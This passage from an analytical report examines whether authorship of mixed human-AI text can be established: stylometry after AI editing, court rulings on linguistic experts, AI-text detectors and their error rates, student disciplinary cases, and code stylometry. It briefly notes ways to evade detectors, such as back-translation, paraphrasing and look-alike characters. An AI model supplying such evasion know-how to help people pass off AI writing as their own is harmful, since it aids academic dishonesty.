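Ordinary editing may make authors harder to identify than deliberate imitation does, because people who don't mean to deceive anyone also use AI to improve their writing. When Malik and Awan had a small language model rewrite the bloggers' posts for clarity and professionalism, LUAR's accuracy fell from 81.5 to 15 per cent. Rewriting by GPT-4o-mini and a Gemini model caused similar losses. Correcting only grammar and spelling reduced accuracy far less, but rewriting still removed most of the evidence LUAR relied on when the model was asked to preserve the author's voice.

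In a test with 20 bloggers, eight original messages were enough to identify every author, but accuracy on rewritten messages levelled off at about 50 per cent as more were added. Heavy rewriting of news articles, however, reduced LUAR's accuracy by only one percentage point, because each journalist covered a regular subject and could still be identified by it. A court that heard only the accuracy figure could mistake evidence of a journalist's topic for evidence of style.

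All the known documents in this experiment came from before modern generative AI. In a current case, Ana may have used an assistant for her routine emails, and an analyst could mistake the assistant's habits for hers. Malik and Awan found that rewriting made different people's texts more alike, so a notice that Ben wrote with the same assistant might look like Ana's work. The analyst may not notice the AI editing. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that stylistic measures were much worse at separating AI-edited text from human writing than from wholly AI-generated text.

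Grant's account of authorship raises a further problem for mixed text. He draws on Love's distinction between supplying the sources for a text, composing its wording, revising it and putting one's name to it. Different people may do each of these. Grant thinks attribution makes sense only when there is good reason to believe that one person wrote the text, or a specified part of it. For example, Ana might dictate the facts for a notice, a model compose it, and Ben correct two sentences before signing it. Comparing the notice with Ana's emails tests only whether the wording is hers, so it could fail to reveal her part in the error if she dictated the wrong deadline.

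An analyst could ask for documents Ana is known to have written before she began using AI. These would be more reliable evidence of her own habits, but they might be several years old, and she may have picked up new habits since then, including some from the assistant.

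## How courts have treated expert testimony on authorship

A linguist may conclude that Ana wrote the false notice to students, but a jury will hear that conclusion only if the judge allows it. American judges have disagreed for decades about whether to allow such testimony. Some have let linguists give an opinion on who wrote a document, while others have let them only point out similarities and left the jury to decide what these prove.

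### The American test for expert evidence

For most of the twentieth century, American judges asked whether scientists generally accepted a method. The test came from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court excluded polygraph evidence. The Supreme Court replaced it for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether an anti-nausea drug had caused birth defects. Judges now have to decide for themselves whether a scientific method is reliable. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for judges, lists the five factors the Court suggested:

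- whether anyone can test the method, and whether anyone has done so
- whether other experts have reviewed it and journals have published it
- how often it gives wrong answers, or might do so
- whether there are standards for using it, and whether its users keep to them
- how widely the relevant scientists accept it

These factors suit laboratory science better than practical experience. According to Selznick's survey of American rulings, *Forensic Linguistics*, courts disagreed about whether to apply them to other experts until *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999). The Supreme Court held that judges must check the reliability of every kind of expert, but may choose the factors that suit the field. In one of its examples, a judge assessing a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odours at a sniff might ask whether others in the trade would accept the tester's training. A judge can likewise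 admit an authorship expert who relies on experience and cannot give an error rate.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now sets the test for admitting expert testimony. The expert must be qualified, help the jury, have enough facts or data, use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case. A 2023 amendment clarified that the party calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. Under the amendment, judges should also watch for experts who overstate their conclusions.

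The burden of proof needed clarifying partly because the *Daubert* opinion had described cross-examination as a way to attack "shaky but admissible evidence". Some readers took this to mean that judges should admit shaky testimony and let the jury evaluate it. The National Academies call this a mistake because the judge must find the testimony reliable before the jury hears it. The judge need not make any finding if nobody objects to the expert. Several states, including Illinois and New York, still use the *Frye* test.

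### The published rulings

Courts accepted comparisons of writing habits before they made much use of linguistics. *Forensic Linguistics*, Shim's critical history of the field, describes a 1976 appeal in which the judges thought a misspelling could identify a writer as well as the way someone crosses a "t". But that same year, a federal judge in California excluded an authorship expert in *United States v. Hearst*, mainly because psycholinguistics had not gained general acceptance.

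Selznick discusses two cases. In *United States v. Clifford*, a trial judge excluded an early computational analysis in 1982 as "insufficiently advanced", but an appeals court reversed the ruling and allowed the jury to consider similarities between the documents. In *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), the court let James Fitzgerald, the FBI agent from the Unabomber case, compare documents for the jury but not say who wrote them.

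Selznick then lists eleven more decisions, the latest from 2022. Two are about voices and nine are about authors, though she counts eight about authors. The table adds *Van Wyk* and *United States v. Zajac* (2010). *Zajac* is not among the eleven.

| What the judge allowed | Cases |
|---|---|
| An opinion on who wrote the document | *McGuire* (2011), *Dutcher* (2019), *Kleiman* (2020) |
| A comparison, without naming an author | *Van Wyk* (2000), *Zajac* (2010), *Coleman* (2014) |
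| An opinion that someone was not the author | *Fahlman* (2012), *Ceglia* (2013), *Masters* (2019) |
| No testimony, for reasons unrelated to the field | *Martin* (2010), *Causey* (2022) |

No judge in the table excluded a linguist entirely on the ground that the field was unreliable. In *Martin*, the party offered the linguist's statement too late. In *Causey*, the linguist would have testified that an undercover agent's online messages did not sound like a 13-year-old's, but the court was concerned with what the defendant had believed.

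The judge in *Van Wyk* objected that forensic stylistics had no known error rate, recognised standards, meaningful peer review or system for accrediting experts. He allowed the expert, Fitzgerald, to help jurors only by pointing out similarities and saying how common each feature was in his experience. By the time of *Zajac*, Fitzgerald had a master's degree in linguistics, and the federal court in Utah accepted that he was qualified but imposed the same limit. Nine years later, in *Dutcher*, the same court allowed a stylistic expert to testify without restriction after only a brief discussion. The Supreme Court's test had not changed between the cases, so the results seem to depend a good deal on the judge.

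The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida gave a fuller defence of such testimony in *Kleiman v. Wright* (2020). The defendant challenged the testimony of Robert Leonard, a linguist who uses stylistic methods. According to Shim, the judge replied that Leonard's method had passed peer review and that federal courts had relied on it in major cases. She left the academic debate about the best method to the jury. Her point about earlier cases is weak, because a judge who admits a method has not tested it. Since the 2023 amendment, a judge who leaves that debate to the jury must also explain more clearly why the method is reliable.

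In *‘A Shifting Precipice of Unsettled Law’?*, a survey of American cases on forensic stylistics, Dundon reads *Kleiman* as limiting Leonard's testimony to similarities and differences. Selznick disputes this and says Leonard could testify that the documents probably shared an author. The disagreement may come from the wording of the ruling, which allowed Leonard to say that the disputed documents were "consistent with" the defendant's language patterns. That is an opinion about authorship, but a much weaker one than saying that the defendant wrote them.

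Accounts of *Coleman*, an Illinois murder case, differ in a similar way. Christopher Coleman was accused of killing his wife after sending threats that seemed to come from someone else. Selznick reports that Leonard could describe similarities between the threats and Coleman's writing but could not identify the author. Solan (2013), citing the trial record in *Intuition versus Algorithm*, says Leonard could call Coleman's authorship a reasonable but unproven hypothesis. Another linguist, Ronald Butters, argued for the defence that there was too little evidence for such inferences. The jury convicted Coleman, but it had also heard that he bought the paint used for one threat and that other threats were on his computer.

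Some courts have been willing to hear expert testimony that a particular person did not write a document. In *Fahlman*, a dispute over a will, a linguist testified that the dead man had not written an important letter. In *Masters*, a prisoner challenging his conviction called a linguist who thought the prisoner had probably not written incriminating documents attributed to him at trial. An expert who rules someone out does not have to show that nobody else writes in the same way. But people change their style for different readers, so two documents in different styles may have the same author.

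Paul Ceglia claimed a large share of Facebook based on emails that he said Mark Zuckerberg had sent. Gerald McMenamin, a specialist in stylistics, compared the emails with Zuckerberg's known writing and concluded that Zuckerberg had not written them. A magistrate judge relied partly on this conclusion in recommending dismissal. Juola, in *Error Treatment in Forensic Authorship Attribution*, notes that nine of the 11 features McMenamin compared differed, including apostrophes and the spelling of "cannot". He adds that the statistical significance of this result was unclear, as was McMenamin's reason for choosing those features. If two emails by the same person often differ on nine of the 11, these differences are very weak evidence that Zuckerberg did not write the emails.

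Published decisions give a poor idea of how often experts testify. Solan explains that most appeals come from parties whose experts the trial judge excluded, and appeals courts usually defer to the trial judge. When neither side objects, or each side calls its own linguist, there may be no ruling to publish. In *McGuire*, a New Jersey murder case, Fitzgerald testified for the prosecution and Carole Chaski, who uses computational methods, for the defence. The appeals court mentioned them only in passing.

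### English cases and the cusum method

In 2013, English courts had less demanding criteria for admitting expert evidence than the *Daubert* standard. That year, Coulthard's *On Admissible Linguistic Evidence* described his work on a disputed company email. The email came from one executive's account and referred to a phone call earlier that afternoon. Only that executive, two others and possibly their assistant knew enough to have written it. The assistant was also allowed to send emails in that executive's name, so the account did not identify the writer.

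Coulthard searched a database of about 190,000 emails and other texts for distinctive words in the disputed email, such as "disgruntled" (of employees) and "peddling" (of rumours). The chief executive had used most of these distinctive words in other emails that summer. According to Juola, only one of the four candidates could be shown to have made all six main vocabulary choices.

The lawyers wanted Coulthard to say how likely it was that a particular person had written the email. He refused, because only someone who had heard all the evidence could estimate that. He prefers to ask whether the wording is compatible with each candidate's known writing and, if so, to rate how distinctive it is on a five-point scale. American evidence experts at a workshop thought US courts would admit most of his analysis. The English jury could not agree on a verdict, and Coulthard expected to testify again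 at a second trial.

His searches also show how an expert can make ordinary writing look remarkable. Google found 12.8 million uses of "disgruntled" but none of the longer phrase about disgruntled employees and "unsuccessful competitors". The lack of matches for the whole phrase is weak evidence, because research Solan cites found that a string of only six words is usually unique. The useful evidence was that one candidate kept making the same choices elsewhere.

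After a house fire in 2009, prosecutors believed that Christopher Birks had killed his wife, started the fire and sent text messages from her phone to give himself an alibi. Juola reports that Grant compared 18 features of the messages, including the spellings "wen" and "dnt", and concluded that Birks had written them. Grant had to choose between two people whose messages he could examine, which is much easier than finding an unknown writer.

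In the early 1990s, experts in English courts used cumulative sum charts, or cusum, to argue that disputed statements had more than one author. They drew one line showing how sentence lengths departed from the average as the text went on, and another for a supposed habit, such as the use of two- and three-letter words. Where the lines separated, they inferred that someone else had written that part. Independent researchers later found that the method could not reliably tell authors apart. A method that produces numbers and charts may therefore be no more reliable than an expert's impression, and judges may admit it before anyone has tested whether it works.

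### When the truth came out

Neither a ruling that an expert may testify nor the verdict shows that the expert is right. The jury in *McGuire* convicted the defendant of murder but acquitted her of creating the anonymous documents that Fitzgerald had attributed to her. The jurors may have believed Chaski or only had a reasonable doubt. In *Coleman*, the paint and computer evidence could have persuaded the jury without Leonard's testimony.

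Confessions provide somewhat better evidence. Solan recounts an Australian case in which a woman had supposedly left her husband a typed farewell letter. The police suspected he had killed her and written it himself. A linguist found that the letter shared many unusual spellings and grammatical habits with his writing, such as "He threaten me", and none with hers. The husband confessed when he saw the results.

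*Who Wrote This?* (Ainsworth and Juola, 2019) describes a similar success for Leonard. He compared an anonymous letter with one from a known writer and noticed that both letters sometimes used "can't" for "cannot" but never "I'm" for "I am". Both also repeated a verb in successive sentences to make an ironic point. The suspect confessed when confronted with the analysis and went to prison.

These cases show that linguists can notice things that help the police, but not how often linguists are wrong, because a wrongly identified suspect is less likely to confess and an expert is less likely to publish the case. The court may also never learn whether the expert was right. Solan contrasts authorship experts with chess players and neonatal nurses, who see similar situations repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. An expert who rarely gets such feedback can gain a lot of experience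 without becoming more accurate.

William Power, one of six men convicted of the 1974 Birmingham pub bombings, said the police had invented the incriminating part of his confession. Coulthard's analysis indicated that Power was probably not the author of that part. The Court of Appeal quashed the men's convictions in 1991, which supports Coulthard's conclusion, though the court did not have to decide who had composed each sentence.

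Outside the courts, Juola identified J.K. Rowling as the probable author of *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a crime novel published under another name, after a newspaper asked him to check a rumour that she had written it. He used four measures of style to compare the book with one novel by Rowling and one by each of three other British women. He ruled out any author who was not among the two closest matches on every measure, which left only Rowling. She later confirmed that she had written the book. But Juola already had her name from the rumour, and he could compare whole novels.

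Donald Foster, an American professor of literature, had a similar early success. In 1996 he named the journalist Joe Klein as the anonymous author of the political novel *Primary Colors*, and Klein eventually admitted it. Foster had also attributed a funeral elegy from 1612 to Shakespeare, but in 2002 he accepted that John Ford was the more likely author. In 2003 he published an article that connected Steven Hatfill, a scientist, with the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States. Hatfill sued, the parties settled, and the Justice Department later cleared him. Foster made neither mistake in court, but a judge who knew only about the *Primary Colors* case would have had too much confidence in his judgement.

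### Blind tests and untested opinions

Ainsworth and Juola think authorship analysis should be a model for other forensic fields. Since 2004, researchers have run competitions in which teams analyse documents without knowing who wrote them. The organisers then reveal the answers and publish each team's accuracy. In one problem from the first competition, the best method correctly attributed 11 of 13 essays, while guessing would have got about one right.

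In a 2013 competition, 18 teams tried to determine whether two sets of passages from computer science textbooks had the same author. Two did worse than guessing, eight were right at least 70 per cent of the time, and a combination of all the teams' answers reached 86.7 per cent. The next year, 11 of 13 teams beat the previous winner on a set of essays, and all 13 beat it on novels. The public results helped researchers drop poor methods and improve good ones.

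Blind testing matters because even skilled examiners can see what they expect to see. Ainsworth and Juola describe an experiment in which Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had previously declared a match, and told them that the prints came from a notorious case of mistaken identification. Three now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and only one gave the same answer as before. Because of the same risk, Grant now keeps case details from the analyst where he can.

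Ainsworth and Juola's evidence mostly concerns computational methods. They concede that stylistic experts had few ways to test their conclusions in the past, but note that an untested method isn't necessarily wrong. In 2017 the professional association of forensic linguists held a workshop where stylistic and computational analysts worked on ten sets of documents. The workshop was a promising start, but it cannot validate the opinions courts had already heard.

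Multiplying the error rates of several authorship tests can understate the chance that all of them are wrong. Juola calculates that if one test is wrong 30 per cent of the time, three independent tests will all be wrong only 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3³). But tests on the same document are seldom independent. For example, the phrase "of the" affects counts of common words, word pairs and short sequences of letters, all of which he used for *The Cuckoo's Calling*. Something unusual about the document that distorts one of these measures may distort the others too, which would make the real error rate higher than 2.7 per cent.

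Solan illustrates the judge's difficulty with two invented experts. Lucy uses an algorithm that was right in 88 per cent of her tests. Lacy looks for 36 features that she has found useful in past cases, but has never measured her accuracy. Lacy might be better than Lucy, particularly if she accepts only easy cases, or she might just be persuasive. Courts tend to prefer experts like Lucy because such experts can tell the jury how much confidence their answers deserve.

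Selznick would admit both computational and stylistic analysis, treating the first as science and the second as specialised knowledge of the kind discussed in *Kumho Tire*. But she acknowledges that there seem to be no studies comparing stylistic linguists with ordinary people at identifying authors. She relies instead on police use of stylistic analysis and on earlier courts' decisions to admit it. Police use shows that the method can produce leads, and the earlier rulings show what judges have been willing to accept, but neither gives the jury an error rate.

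Shim's more basic objection is that nobody has shown that each person's language is uniquely identifiable, and that experts disagree about which habits to examine. Selznick, like Grant, answers that a court often has to choose among only a few people. Millions of people may share a rare blood type, but it is still strong evidence if only one of three suspects has it. This is a good answer when the list of suspects is reliable, although a blood type is easier to establish than a writing habit.

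Solan points out a weakness in the compromise of letting an expert compare documents without naming an author. Jurors still have to infer who wrote the document, and they don't know how often such similarities mislead people. Withholding the conclusion may not help much if the similarities are chosen to suggest it. But excluding the expert altogether can be unfair to the defence. Solan credits Coulthard with the example of a prosecutor who shows the jury that a letter and the defendant's writing contain the same errors. The defendant may need an expert to show that other possible authors make them too.

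Solan suggests testing individual experts on documents of known authorship until researchers have developed better methods. Juola would prefer to test methods, so that the result does not depend on who uses them. When a stylistic expert's method is largely personal judgement, it is hard to see how to test the method separately from the expert.

### Mixed work in court

The authorship rulings on Selznick's list all involve human candidate authors. Mikros argues that generative AI creates new uncertainty under *Daubert* and *Kumho Tire*, and that linguists will have to measure error and bias across more varied groups of writers. If Ana's assistant rewrote the disputed notice, the university could not satisfy Rule 702 by citing an error rate measured on unedited emails.

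A judge might let an expert compare the texts but not give an opinion on who wrote them, as in *Van Wyk*. That would be riskier with mixed text, because jurors may not know which of the shared phrases came from the assistant. The expert should therefore have to compare the notice with text the same assistant produced for other people.

In the company email case, Coulthard examined vocabulary and typing mistakes, but noted that a spell-checker can hide such mistakes. An AI assistant can also replace the vocabulary, which could leave an expert with neither kind of evidence.

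In the enrolment case, the student has even less evidence of authorship. The faulty expression, 1/0, is three characters long, and nobody could identify a programmer's style from it. An expert could examine the surrounding code, but the model might have written that code even if the programmer wrote the expression. Before the jury could hear the expert's testimony, the student would have to persuade the judge that the expert's method was reliable for code that people and models write together.

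## Whether the AI-written parts of a mixed text can be identified

An AI-text detector is software that estimates whether an AI model wrote all or part of a text. If Ana's assistant rewrote the false notice to students, an analyst may find few of her writing habits in it, but a detector might still find traces of the assistant. The best detectors are now good at telling a wholly human text from a wholly AI-generated one, at least in tests. They are much worse at working out what a person and a model each contributed to the same text.

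### How detectors work

Many detectors are classifiers trained on texts known to be human-written and texts known to be AI-generated, from which they learn the features that separate the two. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between 24 detectors at PAN, a series of public competitions in text analysis. The winner, by Macko, was a language model retrained to sort human from AI text. A classifier learns only from the examples it gets, so it may do badly on other kinds of writing or on text from newer models.

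Other detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model writes by estimating how likely each possible next word is and usually picking a likely one, so a text made up mostly of likely words is more likely to be AI-generated. A detector can use the same kind of model to calculate how likely each word in a finished text was. After "Students must submit the form by", for example, "Friday" might have a probability of 20 per cent and "moonlight" almost none. Binoculars, a well-known detector of this type, compares the predictions of two related models to allow for unusual subjects, which can make even AI-generated text less predictable.

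People also write predictable text. The contest included an excerpt from the 1992 Maastricht Treaty, and most detectors gave it at least some chance of being AI-generated.

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's output. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. In human writing, about 50 per cent of the words will be favoured ones. If the figure for watermarked text is 70 per cent, a 200-word notice written entirely by the assistant would contain about 140 favoured words. Fewer than one in ten million human notices of that length would contain that many by chance.

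If the assistant wrote only 50 of the 200 words, the notice would contain about 110 favoured words, 35 from the assistant and 75 from Ana. About one in eleven notices written entirely by people would contain at least that many, so the watermark would be weak evidence that the assistant wrote anything. A watermark also helps only if the developer added one, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave it out.

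### False accusations

A detector can have a high overall score and still label many human texts as AI-generated, which can lead to false accusations. These errors are called false positives, and AI-generated texts that the detector misses are called false negatives. Macko's detector had a false-positive rate of 0.6 per cent and a false-negative rate of 1.8 per cent, averaged over test sets that included old novels, short essays and news articles. The organisers' version of Binoculars had rates of 26.3 and 17.3 per cent, although they had set it to maximise overall accuracy instead of avoiding false positives. Another entry labelled every text as AI-generated and still got an overall score of 0.87 out of 1.

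The proportion of accusations that are false also depends on how many people used AI. For example, a university might check 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100.

| | Macko's detector | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| AI essays it flags, out of 100 | 98 | 83 |
| Human essays it flags, out of 900 | 5 | 237 |
| Share of flagged essays that AI wrote | 95% | 26% |

About three in four of the accused students would be innocent with Binoculars, compared with about one in twenty with Macko's detector. But if AI wrote only 10 of the 1,000 essays, Macko's detector would correctly flag about ten and wrongly flag about six, so more than a third of the accused would be innocent. The likelihood ratio for a flag is about 164 with Macko's detector and about 3 with Binoculars, but the university can't work out from either figure how many of its students cheat.

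The rates may also differ for the university's own students. Mikros warns of high false-positive rates for people writing in English as a second language. GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026), a page by a company that sells essay reviews, cites a Stanford study in which detectors flagged 61 per cent of essays by non-native writers. One likely reason is that people with a smaller vocabulary choose more predictable words. That study is several years old, and newer detectors may be fairer, but the PAN contest gives no separate false-positive rate for non-native writers. If Macko's detector had a false-positive rate of 10 per cent for non-native writers, it would flag about 90 of their 900 honest essays, and nearly half of the accused would be innocent.

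A student who wants to cheat can often avoid detection. In one contest, a team submitted AI-generated texts it had translated into Hindi and back, which fooled the detectors 62.5 per cent of the time on average. Macko's detector missed 42 per cent of texts that another program had paraphrased, though the paraphrasing often produced gibberish. Mikros adds that a writer can swap letters for near-identical characters from other alphabets. Honest students take no such precautions, so a detector may be better at catching careless users of AI than deliberate cheats.

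### When a person and a model both contributed

These error rates come from a test with only two possible answers, human or AI, but a mixed text can be produced in many ways. Ana might draft the notice and ask the assistant to polish it, or the assistant might draft it and Ana make changes. Either way, the result contains both human and AI wording, often within one sentence. Bevendorff and colleagues describe an experiment in which Saha and Feizi had AI models change from 1 to 75 per cent of the words in 300 human texts. No particular percentage turns a human text into an AI one, so a detector that answers only "human" or "AI" has to use an arbitrary cutoff.

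In a second PAN task, detectors had to sort about 140,000 texts into six categories. Macko won again, with an F1 score of 0.65. F1 combines the share of a category's texts that a detector finds with the share of its labels that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. A standard classifier that the organisers trained for comparison scored 0.48. The table shows the winning system's results for each category.

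| How the text was written | Correctly labelled | Most common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | 63% | Human, then AI-polished (33%) |
| Human, then AI-polished | 85% | AI, then AI-disguised (6%) |
| AI, then disguised by AI as human | 68% | Human, then AI-polished (24%) |
| Human opening, AI continuation | 74% | AI, then AI-disguised (13%) |
| Alternating human and AI passages | 95% | Human, then AI-polished (2%) |
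| AI, then human-edited | 2% | Human, then AI-polished (39%) |

The last row is the most worrying for assigning responsibility. An employee who lets a model write a document and then changes a few sentences has produced an ordinary kind of mixed text. The detector recognised only 61 of 2,557 such texts, and in 39 per cent of cases it treated the human as the original writer and the AI as the editor. It gave the label "AI, then human-edited" to 1,803 texts and was nearly always wrong; 235 of them were written entirely by people. The category made up only about 0.5 per cent of the training examples, so more examples might improve the result.

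The 95 per cent success rate for alternating passages is less impressive than it looks, because those passages all came from one collection, which combined human sentences with output from a single small Llama model.

Results also varied with the type of writing. The winning system correctly labelled 97 per cent of the texts in one set of academic peer reviews but 40 per cent in a set of everyday documents such as emails, administrative letters and reports. No entrant correctly labelled more than 48 per cent of the everyday documents. Ana's notice is much more like those documents than like a peer review.

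### Finding the AI's sentences

A court might care about only one sentence of a document, so researchers have tried to identify which parts of a text AI wrote. *Automatic Authorship Analysis in Human-AI Collaborative Writing* (Richburg, Bao and Carpuat, 2024) tested existing tools on texts that people and AI had written together. Detectors that used numerical representations of an author's style did better than earlier detectors. Identifying the human author was harder in these texts than in purely human ones.

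Bevendorff and colleagues describe a collection of 1,447 writing sessions in which people could ask GPT-3 to suggest sentences. Writers chose the suggestions they liked and often edited them, so the AI's sentences partly reflected human taste. Authorship also often switched between the person and GPT-3 from one sentence to the next, which left only short passages to analyse.

Later systems aim for finer detail. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (Zou, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) cites SeqXGPT, which labels individual sentences, and HACo-Det, which labels individual words. It also cites RACE, a 2026 system that tries to identify a text's creator and editor separately. That is closer to what a court needs than a percentage for the whole document. But a wrong date in the notice, like the 1/0 in the enrolment program, would be too short to show who or what wrote it.

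### Who contributed the idea

Even correctly labeling every word as human or AI-written would not show whether a peer reviewer came up with the criticisms or took them from AI, the distinction Ye drew. Zou and colleagues tried to detect this difference. They collected 12,660 human reviews of 4,057 scientific papers, all from before 2022, when reviewers were unlikely to have used a chatbot. They then had three AI models polish the reviews, expand a reviewer's main criticisms into a full review, or review the papers from scratch.

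GPT-4o labelled the idea in each sentence of the polished and expanded reviews as human, hybrid or AI, depending on whether it followed fully, partly or not at all from what the human had supplied. In the reviews GPT-4o had itself polished, it labelled 91 per cent of the ideas human. In those it had expanded from a reviewer's criticisms, it labelled only 27 per cent human and 69 per cent hybrid.

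The researchers trained a detector to predict these labels from the sentence, its neighbours and the paper under review. It achieved F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.94. When they rewrote the AI's sentences as short, plain statements, the scores fell to between 0.66 and 0.68, so style accounted for much of the detector's original performance. Even the lower scores may be too high, because the researchers left the human reviews unchanged and the detector could still have used the difference in style.

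Some of the remaining success probably came from the ideas themselves. About 83 per cent of the AI's points were generic or already stated in the paper, compared with 40 per cent of the human points. Human reviewers relied on outside knowledge for 28 per cent of their points, and the AI models for 3 per cent. But these are averages, and a lazy human reviewer also makes generic complaints, while a model that can search the literature might make fewer.

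The detector performed especially poorly where human and AI ideas were close together. It scored 0.96 on sentences whose two neighbours shared an origin and 0.53 on those whose neighbours had different origins. Replacing the neighbours with sentences of the same origin from an unrelated review made almost no difference, but replacing them with sentences of a different origin cut the overall score from 0.92 to 0.32. The detector seems to rely heavily on neighbouring ideas sharing a source, which they often don't in a mixed text.

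The study also left out AI reviews that humans had edited, because reliable examples are hard to obtain. In a real dispute, the reviewer's original notes may be unavailable too. Without them, a detector could estimate that a criticism resembles those AI models usually make, but it could not rule out that the reviewer had thought of it first.

### Students accused by a detector

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York, submitted an essay after getting help from a tutor. Turnitin, a detector that many universities use, gave it an AI score of 100 per cent. His parents tried two other detectors, which both gave it a 0 per cent chance of being AI-written. His professor reported that Newby admitted using Grammarly, a writing assistant, but said AI did not write the essay. The university found him responsible and sent him to a plagiarism workshop.

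In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), a New York judge annulled a university's finding that a student, Newby, had used AI to write an essay, and ordered the university to clear his record. She did not decide whether Turnitin was right, because a New York court reviewing a private university's discipline of a student asks only whether the decision had a rational basis and whether the university substantially followed its own rules. The professor had later emailed Newby suggesting that he tell the university again that AI had not written the essay, which undermined the accusation. The university had also ignored results from other detectors, denied Newby an adviser of his choice, and let the official who issued the finding decide the appeal.

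GradPilot lists five other American lawsuits by students accused of using AI, some of which involved no detector. In February 2026, a Minnesota appeals court upheld a doctoral student's expulsion, for which the university had relied on faculty members' judgement as well as a detector. Yale suspended Thierry Rignol, a native French speaker, after a detector flagged his exam. He lost an early request for a court order in 2025, but his case was still pending when GradPilot compiled its list. By GradPilot's count, no court had ruled that detectors themselves are unlawful.

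In a California case from May 2026, Turnitin gave a pupil's essay a score of 76 per cent. The score is an estimate of the share of the text that AI produced, not the probability that the pupil cheated. A teacher who confuses the two could treat a doubtful result as strong evidence.

GradPilot also describes a University of California, Davis, student who was accused in 2023 and cleared his name with the edit history of his Google document. An edit history records when text appeared and how it changed, so it can support an honest student's account much better than a second detector can.

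### Workado and proposed Rule 707

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, took action against Workado for advertising its AI-text detector as more than 98 per cent accurate across all types of text. The FTC alleged in *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) that the detector's model had been trained to classify only academic writing, although customers used it for marketing material. In tests on non-academic AI-generated text, the model was right only about 53 per cent of the time. That figure doesn't measure how often it wrongly labelled human writing as AI-generated.

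The agency approved a final order on 28 August 2025, according to *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, a commentary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Workado may no longer make claims about its detectors without reliable evidence, and must publish a description of that evidence. The 53 per cent figure remains an allegation, because Workado settled without admitting or denying it. The order should make Workado's advertising more honest, but it sets no minimum accuracy for detectors in general.

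American courts have no special rule for detector results. An expert who relies on such a result must satisfy Rule 702, which requires reliable methods. But a university might instead offer the result through an administrator who pasted the notice into a detector and printed the answer. According to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), Rule 702 does not clearly apply to AI output that a party offers without an expert.

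Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by holding such output to the same standards as expert testimony. Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee that drafted it. Under a revised version from May 2026, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result, although a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

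In May, after mixed public comments, the committee decided not to advance the rule. Some people thought it was too early for a rule, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said parties were already using AI evidence without experts, particularly in criminal cases. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The committee then scheduled an October meeting to consider whether it needed such a rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if they revive it, the rule is more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

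Rule 707 would not have helped Newby during his university's disciplinary process, because the federal rules of evidence apply to courts. Most students accused because of a detector's result will depend on their university's own rules.

### What a correct result can prove

Even if a detector correctly identifies the sentence with the wrong deadline as the assistant's work, it wouldn't show whether Ana typed the wrong date into her instructions or typed the right one and the assistant changed it. The first mistake would be hers, while the second might support a claim against the developer. The detector also wouldn't show whether anyone checked the notice before sending it, and it usually wouldn't identify which company's model wrote the sentence.

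Identifying the AI-written parts of the notice matters little if liability falls on whoever approved it. If liability depends on contribution, knowing who or what wrote the sentence containing the error still does not establish who caused it.

A correct result would be more useful if Ana had testified that she wrote every word herself. It would show that this statement was false and give the court a reason to doubt the rest of her testimony. It could also prove that she broke a rule against using AI for official notices. A student who missed the deadline would still have to show that breaking the rule caused the loss, since Ana might have made the same mistake without AI.

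Even a correct finding that Ana wrote the notice would not rule out an AI error. She might have asked a chatbot for the deadline, believed its wrong answer and put it in her own words. To find out where the date came from, the university would need a record of that conversation, which might not exist.

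## Whether code, commits and logs show who did what in software

To find out where the division by zero came from, an investigator can examine the enrolment program or the records that programmers and their tools made while writing it. Researchers can often match a whole file of code to the person or model that wrote it. They do much worse with a single line in a file that people and models wrote together, so the answer will usually depend on whether anyone kept good records.

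### Style in code

Code stylometry infers who wrote a program from the programmer's choices that do not affect how it runs. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2025) lists the main kinds. Layout includes indentation, blank lines and bracket placement. Naming includes the choice between studentCount and student_count. An analyst can also convert the code into a syntax tree, a diagram of its structure, and count patterns such as a loop that contains a condition. Structural habits are harder to hide because renaming a variable or reindenting a file does not change the shape of the tree.

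In *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025) used language models to match code to its authors. The code came from GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share their work. With one known file from each of 500 C++ programmers, the method named the right author 65 per cent of the time. With 686 Java programmers, it was right 68.7 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right well under 1 per cent of the time.

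That is impressive, but the test was simpler than most disputes. Choi and colleagues used only projects with a single contributor, whereas university staff edit each other's files. The code also dated from 2024, when many programmers already used AI assistants, so some of the coding habits may have come from the assistants. People can also disguise their code deliberately. Bisztray and colleagues cite an attack that edited code and misled two older classifiers in 99 per cent of attempts, although Choi and colleagues found that language models resisted such attacks better.

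### Which model wrote the code

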